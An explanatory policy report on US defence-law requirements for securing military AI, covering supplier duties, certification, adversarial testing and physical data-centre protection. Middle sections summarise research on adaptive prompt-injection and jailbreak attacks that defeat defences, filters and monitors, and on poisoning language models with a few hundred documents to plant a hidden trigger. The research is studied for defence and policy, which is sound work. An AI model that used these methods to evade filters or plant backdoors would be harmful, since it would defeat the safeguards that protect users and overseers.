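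A covered entity is anyone with "a contract or other agreement" with the department who develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology. The words "other agreement" cover the flexible deals through which the department buys much of its new technology, and to which DFARS does not generally apply. A developer that publishes an open-weight model and has no agreement with the department has no duties under the law, even if an army unit downloads the model. Congress did not define "acquired", so a company that only sells access to a model might argue that the department has acquired nothing. The reference to hosting suggests that Congress meant to include such companies.

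The Secretary must develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards that covers at least these seven aspects:

1. risks to and from the department's workforce, including insider threats
2. training in AI security and a path for developing experts
3. supply-chain risks, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning
4. tampering by adversaries
5. accidental exposure or theft of AI systems or data
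6. governance, continuous monitoring and incident reporting
7. an evaluation of commercial products that monitor AI systems

The first item mentions only the department's own workforce, whereas RAND worried mostly about employees of the companies that hold the weights. The Secretary could still require suppliers to vet their staff, because the fifth item covers theft by anyone and the list is not exhaustive. But Congress did not state that duty explicitly, and a supplier that objects to vetting could point to the omission.

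### Which view each clause serves

| Clause in Section 1513 | View it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| Cover data poisoning, tampering and other threats to AI | Rules made for AI |
| Make protection proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks from theft or tampering | Rules matched to use |
| Draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend frameworks such as CMMC, as far as feasible | Existing rules |
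| Design additional requirements for all the department's software, as far as feasible | Existing rules |
| Put first the most capable systems, which attackers want most | Protection against foreign states |
| Make the strictest tier similar to the protection of national security systems | Protection against foreign states |
| Bind suppliers by amending DFARS or by similar action | Both AI-specific rules and protection against states |
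| Tailor contract rules narrowly to each technology and task | Rules matched to use, and light requirements |
| Weigh the cost of slowing AI development and deployment | Light requirements |

The DFARS clause helps buyers who cannot see how secure a supplier is, because every supplier would have to meet the same standard. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the procurement rules, similarly argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the rules give vendors a market incentive to design for security.

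In Section 6601, Congress also told the director of the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by nation-states. According to WilmerHale, the guidance will go to private companies as well. Unlike a contract clause, it is not binding, but it could help developers that have no defence contract.

### Where the clauses conflict

Congress wants additional requirements to suit all software, but also wants contract rules "narrowly tailored" to particular AI technologies. The department could meet both aims with one common list of controls and a short overlay for each kind of system, much as NIST is doing.

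CMMC is harder to reconcile with the top tier. It covers only unclassified information, so making it similar to the protection of national security systems would require many additions, and many contractors already find the existing programme demanding. The phrase "to the maximum extent feasible" lets the Secretary use another route for the few companies in the top tier. The same law requires the department to harmonise its cybersecurity rules for contractors by June 2026, as MeriTalk reported, so officials have to simplify the rules while adding a new layer for AI.

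The sharpest conflict is between the top tier and the duty to weigh delay. On a literal reading, that duty applies when the Secretary writes the contract rules, not when he designs the framework. On that reading, cost would not justify leaving the top tier out of the framework, but it could influence how contracts implement it. A Secretary who wanted light rules could therefore produce a strict framework and weak contract clauses.

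Congress asked for "trade space analysis" to make such choices visible. The method sets out the options side by side to show what each one gains and gives up. Suppose that the firm hosting a frontier model faces a 10 percent yearly chance of theft and has three options, with invented figures:

- Two-person approval costs $1 million a year, causes no delay and lowers the chance to 8 percent.
- A separate store for the weights costs $6 million, delays each new version by two weeks and lowers the chance to 3 percent.
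- A manual review of each version costs $7 million, takes six weeks and lowers the chance to 6 percent.

The separate store is cheaper and faster than the manual review and prevents more thefts, so the department can reject the review without deciding what a week's delay is worth. Choosing between the separate store and approval does require valuing the delay, because approval is cheaper and faster but prevents fewer thefts. There are still no reliable figures for that value.

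Hegseth had decided by January that slowness was the greater danger. Lawfare contrasts the cautious parts of the law with his strategy, in which he asks officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the department to favour speed and say that Congress may have to press it to take tampering and other risks seriously. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot cancel the framework, because it may waive only requirements that are not set by statute. But Congress did not write the individual controls into the statute, so the board might still be able to waive those.

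### Two suppliers

Suppose the department contracts directly with one company to host a frontier model and with another to label its drone pictures. The labelling firm counts as a covered entity because its labels are part of the data used to develop a system. If it worked instead for the company that makes the vehicle spotter, it would have no agreement with the department, and any duties would have to come through that company's contract.

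The department has not published a framework, so the duties below are only what each firm could plausibly face under the clauses.

| Subject | Firm that hosts the frontier model | Firm that labels images |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Limit who and what can read the weights, and how much data can leave | Give each worker only the current batch of pictures |
| Tampering | Check the signature on every version before running it | Record who made each label and have others check a sample |
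| Staff | Vet people with access to the weights, and train them | Train workers to report bribes and suspicious pictures |
| Monitoring | Watch for copying and for signs of model extraction | Log downloads and changes to labels |
| Incidents | Report intrusions and attempts to copy the model | Report lost pictures and altered labels |
| Buildings | Guard the servers and control disks that leave | Use a locked room or supervised remote access |
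| Likely tier | The top one, if the model is among the most capable | A lower one, with stricter checks on tampering |

The host probably did not train the model, so under the clause on tailoring it should not be responsible for the training data. The hardest question for the host is which copies of the model the rule should cover. If it serves the same model to the public, identical weights sit on two sets of servers, and a thief will target the less protected set. Covering only the department's copy would therefore do little against theft, but covering every copy would impose something close to military security on the host's public business, which could slow it down considerably. The definition includes the weights "of the trained" system and does not distinguish between copies, so the Secretary will have to specify in the contract rules which ones are covered.

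The protection the labelling firm needs depends on which harm the department considers. Pictures of lorries may be of little use to a thief, but false labels could teach the vehicle spotter to ignore any vehicle with a certain painted mark. Proportional protection would therefore mean modest secrecy for the pictures and strong checks on the accuracy of the labels.

Rechecking a sample of labels costs little, but it can miss deliberate errors. Suppose the firm labels 100,000 pictures, a bribed worker mislabels 500 of them, and a second worker rechecks a random 2 percent. The chance that the sample contains none of the 500 is about 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or one in 24,000. If the bribed worker mislabels only 50, the chance rises to about 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent. Even a sample that contains one of the 50 may not reveal the sabotage. If honest workers get 1 percent of labels wrong, the 2,000 rechecked pictures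 will contain about 20 ordinary mistakes, and one more will not stand out. The firm would have to look for patterns, such as several mistakes by one person on vehicles with the same mark.

Both firms could have duties under Section 1513, but the labelling firm might meet most of its duties by keeping good records. If the department applied the host's requirements to the labelling firm, that firm would probably stop bidding.

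### A separate assessment of models

Section 1513 does not require the department to ask Comiter's basic question, whether it should use AI for a given job at all. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) comes closer to that question. It creates a team, led by the head of the CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. The team must match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the model's final use and set up a process for reviewing and approving uses.

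The Secretary had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team. The framework is due on 1 June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A major system has at least 500 users a year in the department and supports military operations or other official functions. It must also be tied to an important information system, such as one whose compromise would do serious harm. Systems that are only in research or testing do not count.

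Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. If 60 analysts use the vehicle spotter to find targets, it falls below the threshold, while a chatbot that helps 5,000 clerks with personnel files could qualify. They also think the timetable is slow, given that companies release new frontier models several times a year. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 120 days to review its buying process so that it could adopt the latest models quickly. That deadline falls about eight months before the assessment framework is due, and Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear how officials would coordinate the review with the framework.

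Suppliers may find the two frameworks hard to tell apart, because the assessment framework must also contain security requirements. These include FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use. The team must allow the department to rely on assessments by other agencies, which could save a supplier from repeating some tests. Congress did not explain how the assessment framework should fit with the one in Section 1513.

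### What the department has published

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public copy of the Section 1512 policy, the August report, the June update on Section 1513 or the Section 1513 framework. The department may still have met its deadlines, because Congress required it to send the report and the update to committees, not to publish them. The department's chief information officer (DoW CIO) also keeps some policy memos behind a login for holders of government identity cards. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the date for the June update had passed but did not establish whether Congress had received it.

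Congress set no deadline for the framework. The framework must include an implementation plan with timelines, milestones, funding and measures of progress, so those timelines will not exist until it is written. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) compares the framework with CMMC, which began with the defence act for fiscal year 2020 and was not finalised until autumn 2025. At the same pace, the AI rules would be ready in about 2031. The firm also expects them to influence security in the civilian market.

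Some published documents overlap with what Congress asked for. The Department of Defense issued the second version of its AI tailoring guide on 14 July 2025, five months before the law, but the guide could still serve as a basis for the new policy. The chief information officer approved the instruction on accelerated software later, on the day the Section 1512 report was due. Harper reports that it requires parts of the department to assess the risks of each use of AI, check performance before deployment and monitor it afterwards. Development teams must also learn which security flaws AI-written code tends to have. These duties resemble Section 1512's clauses on testing, monitoring and training, but neither Harper nor MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* links the instruction to the law.

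The most visible activity is in training. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) requires the department to add the security challenges of AI to its cybersecurity training by 18 December 2026, one year after enactment. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reported on 17 November, a month before the deadline, that a senior official had described plans for this, but plans do not show that the new courses are ready.

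The department has shown that it can write contract terms for AI within a year. In October 2026, ten months after the White House budget office told agencies to demand "unbiased" language models, it issued standard contract wording that requires them. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output, and that the department can treat the terms as material parts of the contract. Congress ordered the security terms in the same month as the budget office's instructions, but no equivalent wording for them seems to be public. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that the department suspended the second phase of CMMC in July, so the programme that Congress wants the department to extend is itself under review.

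### The bills for fiscal year 2027

Congress could add a deadline in the next defence act, but it had not agreed on one by early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its bill, S. 4784, in June (Ripon Advance, *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked the bill on 14 July because of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). Later that month the House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

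According to Basumallik and colleagues, both bills have provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, using AI agents at scale, and competition among AI suppliers. Their summary gives no deadline for the Section 1513 framework. A draft from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee also included an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework", whose title suggests that it favours speed. Because section numbering restarts each year, this framework is also Section 1512 and is easy to confuse with the 2025 security policy of the same number.

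Some less obvious provisions of the FY2027 bills could affect the security rules more. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the House bill friendlier to industry and the Senate bill more rigid. The House bill would create a team to clear the backlog of changes to DFARS, and Section 1513 depends largely on such a change. The Senate bill would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Section 1513 has no such penalty and sets no deadline for finishing the framework.

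The text was not yet final on 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a bipartisan push to add limits on AI chip exports. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicts that Congress will settle the bill and defence spending at the same time. That would tie the AI provisions to a much larger dispute. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reports that the two chambers had not agreed on spending totals and that a government shutdown was possible after 11 December.

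If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, both versions lapse and lawmakers must start again. Sections 1512 and 1513 remain in force either way. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says they have promised intense oversight of the department's contracts. Committee leaders will be able to hold hearings on what became of the June update and the August report, and issue subpoenas if the department refuses to answer.

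## Whether a machine-learning system can be made secure enough to certify

Whoever writes the framework that Section 1513 requires will have to decide what a supplier must prove. One option is to certify the supplier's process. An auditor would check that the company signed its model files, traced its data and tested each version, but would promise nothing about what an enemy could do to the system. The other option is to certify that the system withstands a particular kind of attack. Comiter leans towards certifying resistance, because he wants operators to judge, before they use a system, how easily an adversary could attack it. Those who would extend existing rules lean towards certifying the process, and NIST's draft overlay lets each organisation choose its own measure of resistance.

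An army buying the vehicle spotter would much prefer a certificate of resistance. The difficulty is finding a test that justifies one.

### Why a passed test proves little

Nobody can test a system on every possible input. If an attacker can only brighten or darken each pixel of the 10,000-pixel picture from the earlier evasion example by one fixed amount, there are still 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Engineers also can't list the weak spots in advance and test only those because, as Musser and colleagues explain, a model's flaws depend on its training data in ways that are hard to predict before training is complete.

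When there are too many cases to test, engineers usually test a random sample. If a system for spotting vehicles gets 1,000 randomly chosen pictures right, they can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.3 percent of such pictures, because a system that failed on 0.3 percent would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting all 1,000 right. This method works for rain and poor light, but an enemy doesn't choose pictures at random and needs only one paint pattern that fools the system.

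Testers therefore also try attacks, mostly ones that other researchers have published. Evtimov and colleagues object that such a benchmark assumes an attacker whose abilities never change. They note that people who knew how a defence worked have repeatedly beaten defences with high scores. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, attributes this partly to the defender committing to an approach first, because an attack takes much less effort when the attacker can respond to that choice. Certification makes this worse, since a certificate describes a fixed version that an enemy then has time to study.

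Keeping a model's design secret offers little protection, because attackers can practise on a substitute model and an insider could leak the design. Testers should therefore assume that attackers know the design.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The best evidence on language models is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it. Some attacks came from automated methods that learned from each failed attempt, and others from a competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

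Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles jobs such as email and scheduling. An attack succeeds if text planted in the agent's reading material makes it carry out the attacker's task. Two of the defences rely on wording. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside material. The attack success rate against these defences was as low as 1 percent with AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, but above 95 percent for both with adaptive attacks. For a third defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent.

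Separate filters that screen text for attacks did little better. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90 percent of the time and the other 71 percent of the time, and combining filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unskilled attackers. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy task and compares its actions in the two runs. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time, and those who knew its design 95 percent, so secrecy helped but not enough to rely on.

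These figures come from a demanding test. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and some saw a filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. The researchers tested the defences on different tasks, so the percentages cannot be used to rank them. Developers have since replaced the models involved, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and current agents may do better or worse. But the human participants broke every defence they faced, even with limited information about their targets.

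An automated test is a poor basis for a certificate. On a selected subset of cases, automated search found a successful attack 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively found one every time. A certifier that relied on the search alone would have wrongly passed almost a third of those cases. Automatic scoring is also unreliable, because the scoring program is often a language model that an attack can fool too. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

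### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. If so, large models would be safer, because the attacker would have to plant far more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this assumption, the largest experiment of its kind up to then. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens for each weight, and each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

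The documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeable damage, and all the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents finished above 200.

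The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. If the attacker had needed 0.1 percent of the data, as previously assumed, the attack would have required 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they *fine-tuned* finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. The poisoned examples taught a model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. An army that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own data therefore can't rely on a large number of clean examples to cancel the effect of a few bad ones that a contractor slips in.

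A rule that capped untrusted data at some small percentage would therefore not protect against poisoning. Spot checks would not help much either. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest models' training data would contain about 155 million documents, one in 620,000 of them poisoned. An inspector would have to read about 1.9 million random documents for a 95 percent chance of finding a poisoned one. Software could pick out gibberish much faster, but a subtler attack might use documents that look ordinary.

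The experiment does not show that anyone can poison a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages, because the researchers did not test whether the fault would survive the safety training that developers normally add. The fault, producing gibberish, is also simple to teach. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Unusually, the defender also has an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

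Certifying resistance nevertheless looks weakest for poisoning, because a tester is unlikely to find a hidden trigger. Records of where the data came from, which belong to the process view, are more useful here than a good test score.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

For some attacks it is possible to prove resistance instead of testing for it. A *certified robustness* guarantee promises that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer to a particular input. The linear classifier from the evasion example shows how this works. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the score cannot move by more than

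ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where |w| is the size of a weight, ignoring its sign. With 10,000 weights of size 0.01, the sum in brackets is 100. A tank that scores +1 therefore keeps its label as long as ε is below 0.01, or about two and a half steps on the 256-step brightness scale. The earlier attack succeeded because it changed each pixel by 0.02. Below the limit, the guarantee holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. The calculation is much harder for a neural network, and the limit that researchers can prove is often smaller than the true one.

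The proof is valid, but it covers only changes that stay within a limit on each pixel, and an enemy who paints a tank has no reason to stay within that limit. If a painted patch covers 500 pixels, 5 percent of the picture, and changes each by 0.5, it can shift the score by 500 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is more than enough to hide the tank. Evtimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made a self-driving car stop or leave its lane by projecting false road signs, pedestrians and lane markings, none of which would count as a small change.

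The guarantee also covers only whether the answer changes, not whether it was right. Papernot notes that a classifier has to choose one of the categories it learned, even for an input that belongs to none of them. A vehicle classifier trained only on tanks and trucks might label a barn a tank, and the guarantee would then mean that small changes to the image would not correct the error. For language models, even defining a small change is hard, since one extra "not" can reverse an instruction and a prompt injection may add a whole paragraph.

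A standard could still require a certified limit where small disturbances are a realistic threat, such as interference on a sensor's data link. It should not let a supplier describe the result as proof that the model resists attack.

### Trials on vehicles and drones

Good evidence on physical attacks against military systems is much scarcer. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Department of Defense, has run two programmes on the subject. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), aimed to replace defences that stop only one known attack with ones that stop broad categories of attack, and to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable.

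GARD mainly produced tools. DARPA's *GARD* page lists a virtual test platform called Armory, a software toolbox for attacking and defending models, and sample defences for researchers to practise on. It also lists APRICOT, a collection of pictures for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in real scenes. DARPA (2021) explains that Armory tests defences against known attacks and lets researchers vary the scenarios. This makes results easier to repeat, but a defence that passes may still fail against an attack designed to defeat it.

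DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA gave some of GARD's tools to the CDAO as the programme was ending. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, described GARD's defences as state of the art. He illustrated the danger with the example of a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus, but did not present this as the result of a field trial. DARPA's public description of GARD contains no findings about deployed systems.

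DARPA was still looking for those findings a year later, when its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). It explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The lack of demonstrations could mean that the systems are safer than laboratory results suggest, or that nobody has attacked them hard enough.

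SABER is meant to build a red team that can find out whether a machine-learning system can be made secure enough to certify. The plan runs for 24 months, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. After four months of preparation, the team spends nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles in four exercises, then repeats the work with drones. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy can also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

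The design accounts for some weaknesses of laboratory tests. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will get different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much an attacker's inside knowledge matters. When a bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough on a vehicle with both cameras and a laser scanner, DARPA replied that the team would have to consider several sensors.

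Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for SABER in February 2026. The company will develop physical, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques for SABER's assessments. No results seem to be public yet, and DARPA may well keep the most useful ones secret. For now, standards writers cannot base the vehicle spotter's required level of resistance on how comparable systems perform in the field.

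One encouraging sign is that physical attacks tend to fail in some video frames, and Evtimov and colleagues suggest treating that flicker as a possible warning of an attack. If a paint pattern hid a lorry in 70 percent of frames, and the frames were independent, the lorry would stay hidden in all of ten frames only about 3 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰). The real figure would be higher because neighbouring frames look alike. An army that checked every flicker would also chase more false alarms. Even so, testing such a system on single pictures would make it look weaker than it is.

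### What a standard can require

A certificate can contain several kinds of claim, and some are much easier to establish than others.

| Claim | What a tester can establish |
|---|---|
| This is the weights file that the company signed | Almost certain, unless someone stole the signing key |
| The mail assistant cannot write to outside addresses | As much as for ordinary software, because a separate program enforces the rule |
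| Changing each pixel by less than 0.01 will not alter the answer for this picture | A proof, for models simple enough to analyse |
| Five experts spent a month trying to hide a lorry and failed | Only that these experts failed |
| No paint pattern can hide a lorry | Nothing |

The second claim is the most promising for AI agents. If injected text can take over the model more than nine times in ten, the standard should be based on the assumption that it will, and should limit what the model can then do. A mail assistant that cannot write to outside addresses may still produce a false summary, but it cannot email the user's private messages to a stranger. A tester can check this rule by trying to send such messages directly, without having to find a clever prompt. The limits make the assistant less useful, and they cannot prevent harm through actions it needs for its job, such as deleting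 appointments when it manages a calendar.

For the fourth claim, the certificate should state who attacked the system, for how long, and what they knew about it. Independent testers have less reason than the supplier to stop early. They should get full details of the defences, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for human red teams. A result such as "no successful attack in 200 hours" does not prove that the system is secure, but a buyer can compare it with the effort a likely enemy would make.

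Monitoring can make an attack harder. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew everything about the system, and suggest cutting off anyone who sends several suspicious inputs. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker with 300 attempts succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Blocking the attacker after five attempts reduces this to about 5 percent. But an attacker with many accounts can get around the block, and an army that has captured the vehicle spotter can practise on it without sending the owner any queries.

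The standard can also require a fallback. Papernot suggests withholding answers when the model's confidence is low, which at least makes the attacker work harder. For the vehicle spotter, pictures with low-confidence answers would go to an analyst. But in Lohn's example, a model classified an altered picture of a castle as a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence, so the analysts should also see a sample of the confident answers. A tester could switch the model off during an exercise and measure how well the unit copes without it.

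Any update can invalidate earlier test results, so a certificate has to apply to a particular version. For models that keep learning, Papernot proposes comparing each new version with the current one on data held back from training, and discarding the new version if its performance differs too much. This would catch clumsy tampering but probably not a hidden trigger. Human attackers find more weaknesses than automated attacks do, but a full human test of each version would be hard to fit into the 30 days that Hegseth allows for fielding new models. A compromise would be to run automated attacks on every version and add human testing after major changes or when the system gains access to new tools or data. Versions tested only by automated attacks could still have weaknesses that people would have found, which is another reason to limit the damage a compromised version can do.

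### The comparison with ordinary software

Supporters of certification can reply that nobody proves ordinary software secure either. FedRAMP approves cloud services without proving them free of flaws, and government agencies still find the approval useful. Papernot cites the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who noted that no real-world system is perfectly secure. People buy locks even though burglars can break into most houses. Security makes an attack harder, and the owner weighs the cost of more protection against the cost of recovering from a break-in.

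The reply is convincing against anyone who demands proof before allowing any certificate. It is weaker as a defence of certifying a model by itself, because the owner of a model will more often have to leave a known flaw in place, as Musser and colleagues expect. An ordinary program is sound again, as far as anyone knows, once its maker has patched it. Making an attack slower also helps less when the attacker has ample resources. If attacking the image classifier took a month instead of an afternoon, that would probably satisfy a supermarket that uses it to sort stock, but a hostile army could easily spend a month on the attack.

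A useful certificate for a machine-learning system would list the known flaws that the supplier has not fixed. For each flaw, it would name the sensor, access rule or person meant to catch the resulting error, so that the buyer can check whether its own organisation has that safeguard.

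## How data centres, chips and field equipment should be physically protected

Some of the safeguards listed on such a certificate will be physical, such as a guarded server room or a seal on a drone's computer, and Section 1513 calls for physical security standards as well as cyber ones. One objection is that the money would do more good elsewhere, because a spy who can copy a model over the internet doesn't need to break into the building where it is stored.

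Suppose, for example, that a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights by hacking for $2 million, by bribing a maintenance technician for $5 million, or by breaking into the building for $20 million. It would choose hacking, even if a thicker wall doubled the cost of a break-in. If the company improved its software until hacking cost $30 million, the service would bribe the technician instead. The company would have raised the cost of hacking by $28 million but the cost of stealing the weights by only $3 million.

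A company with weak passwords should therefore fix them before it hires more guards, while one that already resists hackers gains little more security until it protects its doors and staff. But companies can't leave physical protection until last, because walls, power lines and secure hardware take years to plan. The complaint also applies only to theft. Someone who wants to disable a service may not need to hack anything, and in 2026 Iran knocked out commercial data centres with drones.

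### Doors, technicians and stray signals

An ordinary commercial data centre has guards, fences, cameras and alarms. Operators of a site that holds sensitive models can also divide it into zones. A cleaner's badge then opens the offices, a technician's badge opens one machine hall during a booked shift, and only a few people can open the cage around the servers that hold the weights.

Zones also slow a burglar down, but only the delay after the first alarm helps the guards. Suppose a burglar needs two minutes to get over the fence and reach the building, three to force the door, and four to open the cage and pull out the disks. The guards take seven minutes to respond. An alarm on the fence gives them 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 minutes, so they arrive in time. If the first alarm goes off when the door gives way, they have only four minutes and arrive three minutes late.

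Many sites would need the police for anything their own guards can't handle. Police1's opinion article *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* urges companies to plan with the local police, so that officers responding to an emergency already know what the building does.

Maintenance workers are harder to keep out than burglars, because the power and cooling equipment they repair runs through every zone of a data centre. Besides vetting them, the operator can have someone escort them, but the escort must know enough about the equipment to tell a repair from sabotage. The operator can also shred broken disks on site instead of returning them to the manufacturer, though this may mean giving up a refund.

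Changing currents in a computer's circuits give off faint radio waves, and a receiver outside the building can sometimes use them to reconstruct the data being processed. *TEMPEST* is the usual name for the study of such leaks and protection against them. Defences include metal shielding, filters on cables, and a guarded strip of land wide enough for the signal to fade.

At an assumed 1,000 bits a second, a leak would take about 250 years to reveal the weights of a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 1,000 = 8 × 10⁹ seconds), but only about a quarter of a second to reveal a 256-bit encryption key. An enemy who already has an encrypted copy of the model needs only the key, so shielding makes most sense around the equipment that handles keys and the screens that show classified answers. Shielding a whole machine hall costs far more because the openings for air, pipes and power also need protection.

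### Power and cooling as targets

An attacker who can't reach the servers can still stop them by wrecking the chillers that cool them. The Modern War Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point, notes that a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, against 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Nearly all of that power turns into heat. If 200 litres of water circulate through a 100-kilowatt rack, warming the water by one degree takes 200 × 4.2 = 840 kilojoules, which the rack gives off in 8.4 seconds. If the chillers fail, the water warms by 20 degrees in under three minutes and the rack has to shut down. Backup generators don't help if the chillers themselves are wrecked, and chillers often stand on the roof or in the yard, outside the best-guarded zones.

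Cooling systems that draw in outside air may also let soot from a fire reach the servers. Ukrainian drones hit a data centre of the Russian company Yandex at Sasovo on 8 October 2026. According to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack*, Yandex confirmed a fire and suspended operations, but would not say whether the attack had damaged the two AI supercomputers it had housed there. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) relays an investigation by the news site T-invariant, which blames a cooling system of this kind. Soot supposedly got into the racks and short-circuited the servers. Yandex has not confirmed this, and a Ukrainian outlet has reasons to exaggerate the damage. The mechanism is still plausible enough for operators with similar cooling to check whether they can close the vents quickly.

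### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In Bahrain, a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two researchers at the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. In AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), AWS reports structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting.

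AWS had planned for the loss of a building. It splits each region into at least three *availability zones*, which can take over from one another. AP notes that the zones in a region all lie within 100 kilometres of each other. This arrangement protects customers against a local fire or flood, but a drone campaign can reach every zone. In the UAE, the strikes significantly impaired two of the three zones, according to an AWS statement reproduced in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*. The third kept running, but some of its services were also affected because they depended on the damaged zones.

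Bahrain fared worse. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports a second disruption later in March. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that another zone failed in April and the whole region went offline. Customers who had not moved their systems by then could no longer do so. MongoDB, a database company, told users in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that its systems in Bahrain could not be moved to another region, backed up or restored.

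More than six months after the first strikes, over 130 AWS services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and only five in each place were working again. These counts come from Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. It said most customers had already relocated. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quotes the company as having "exhausted every option" for the remaining customers in Bahrain.

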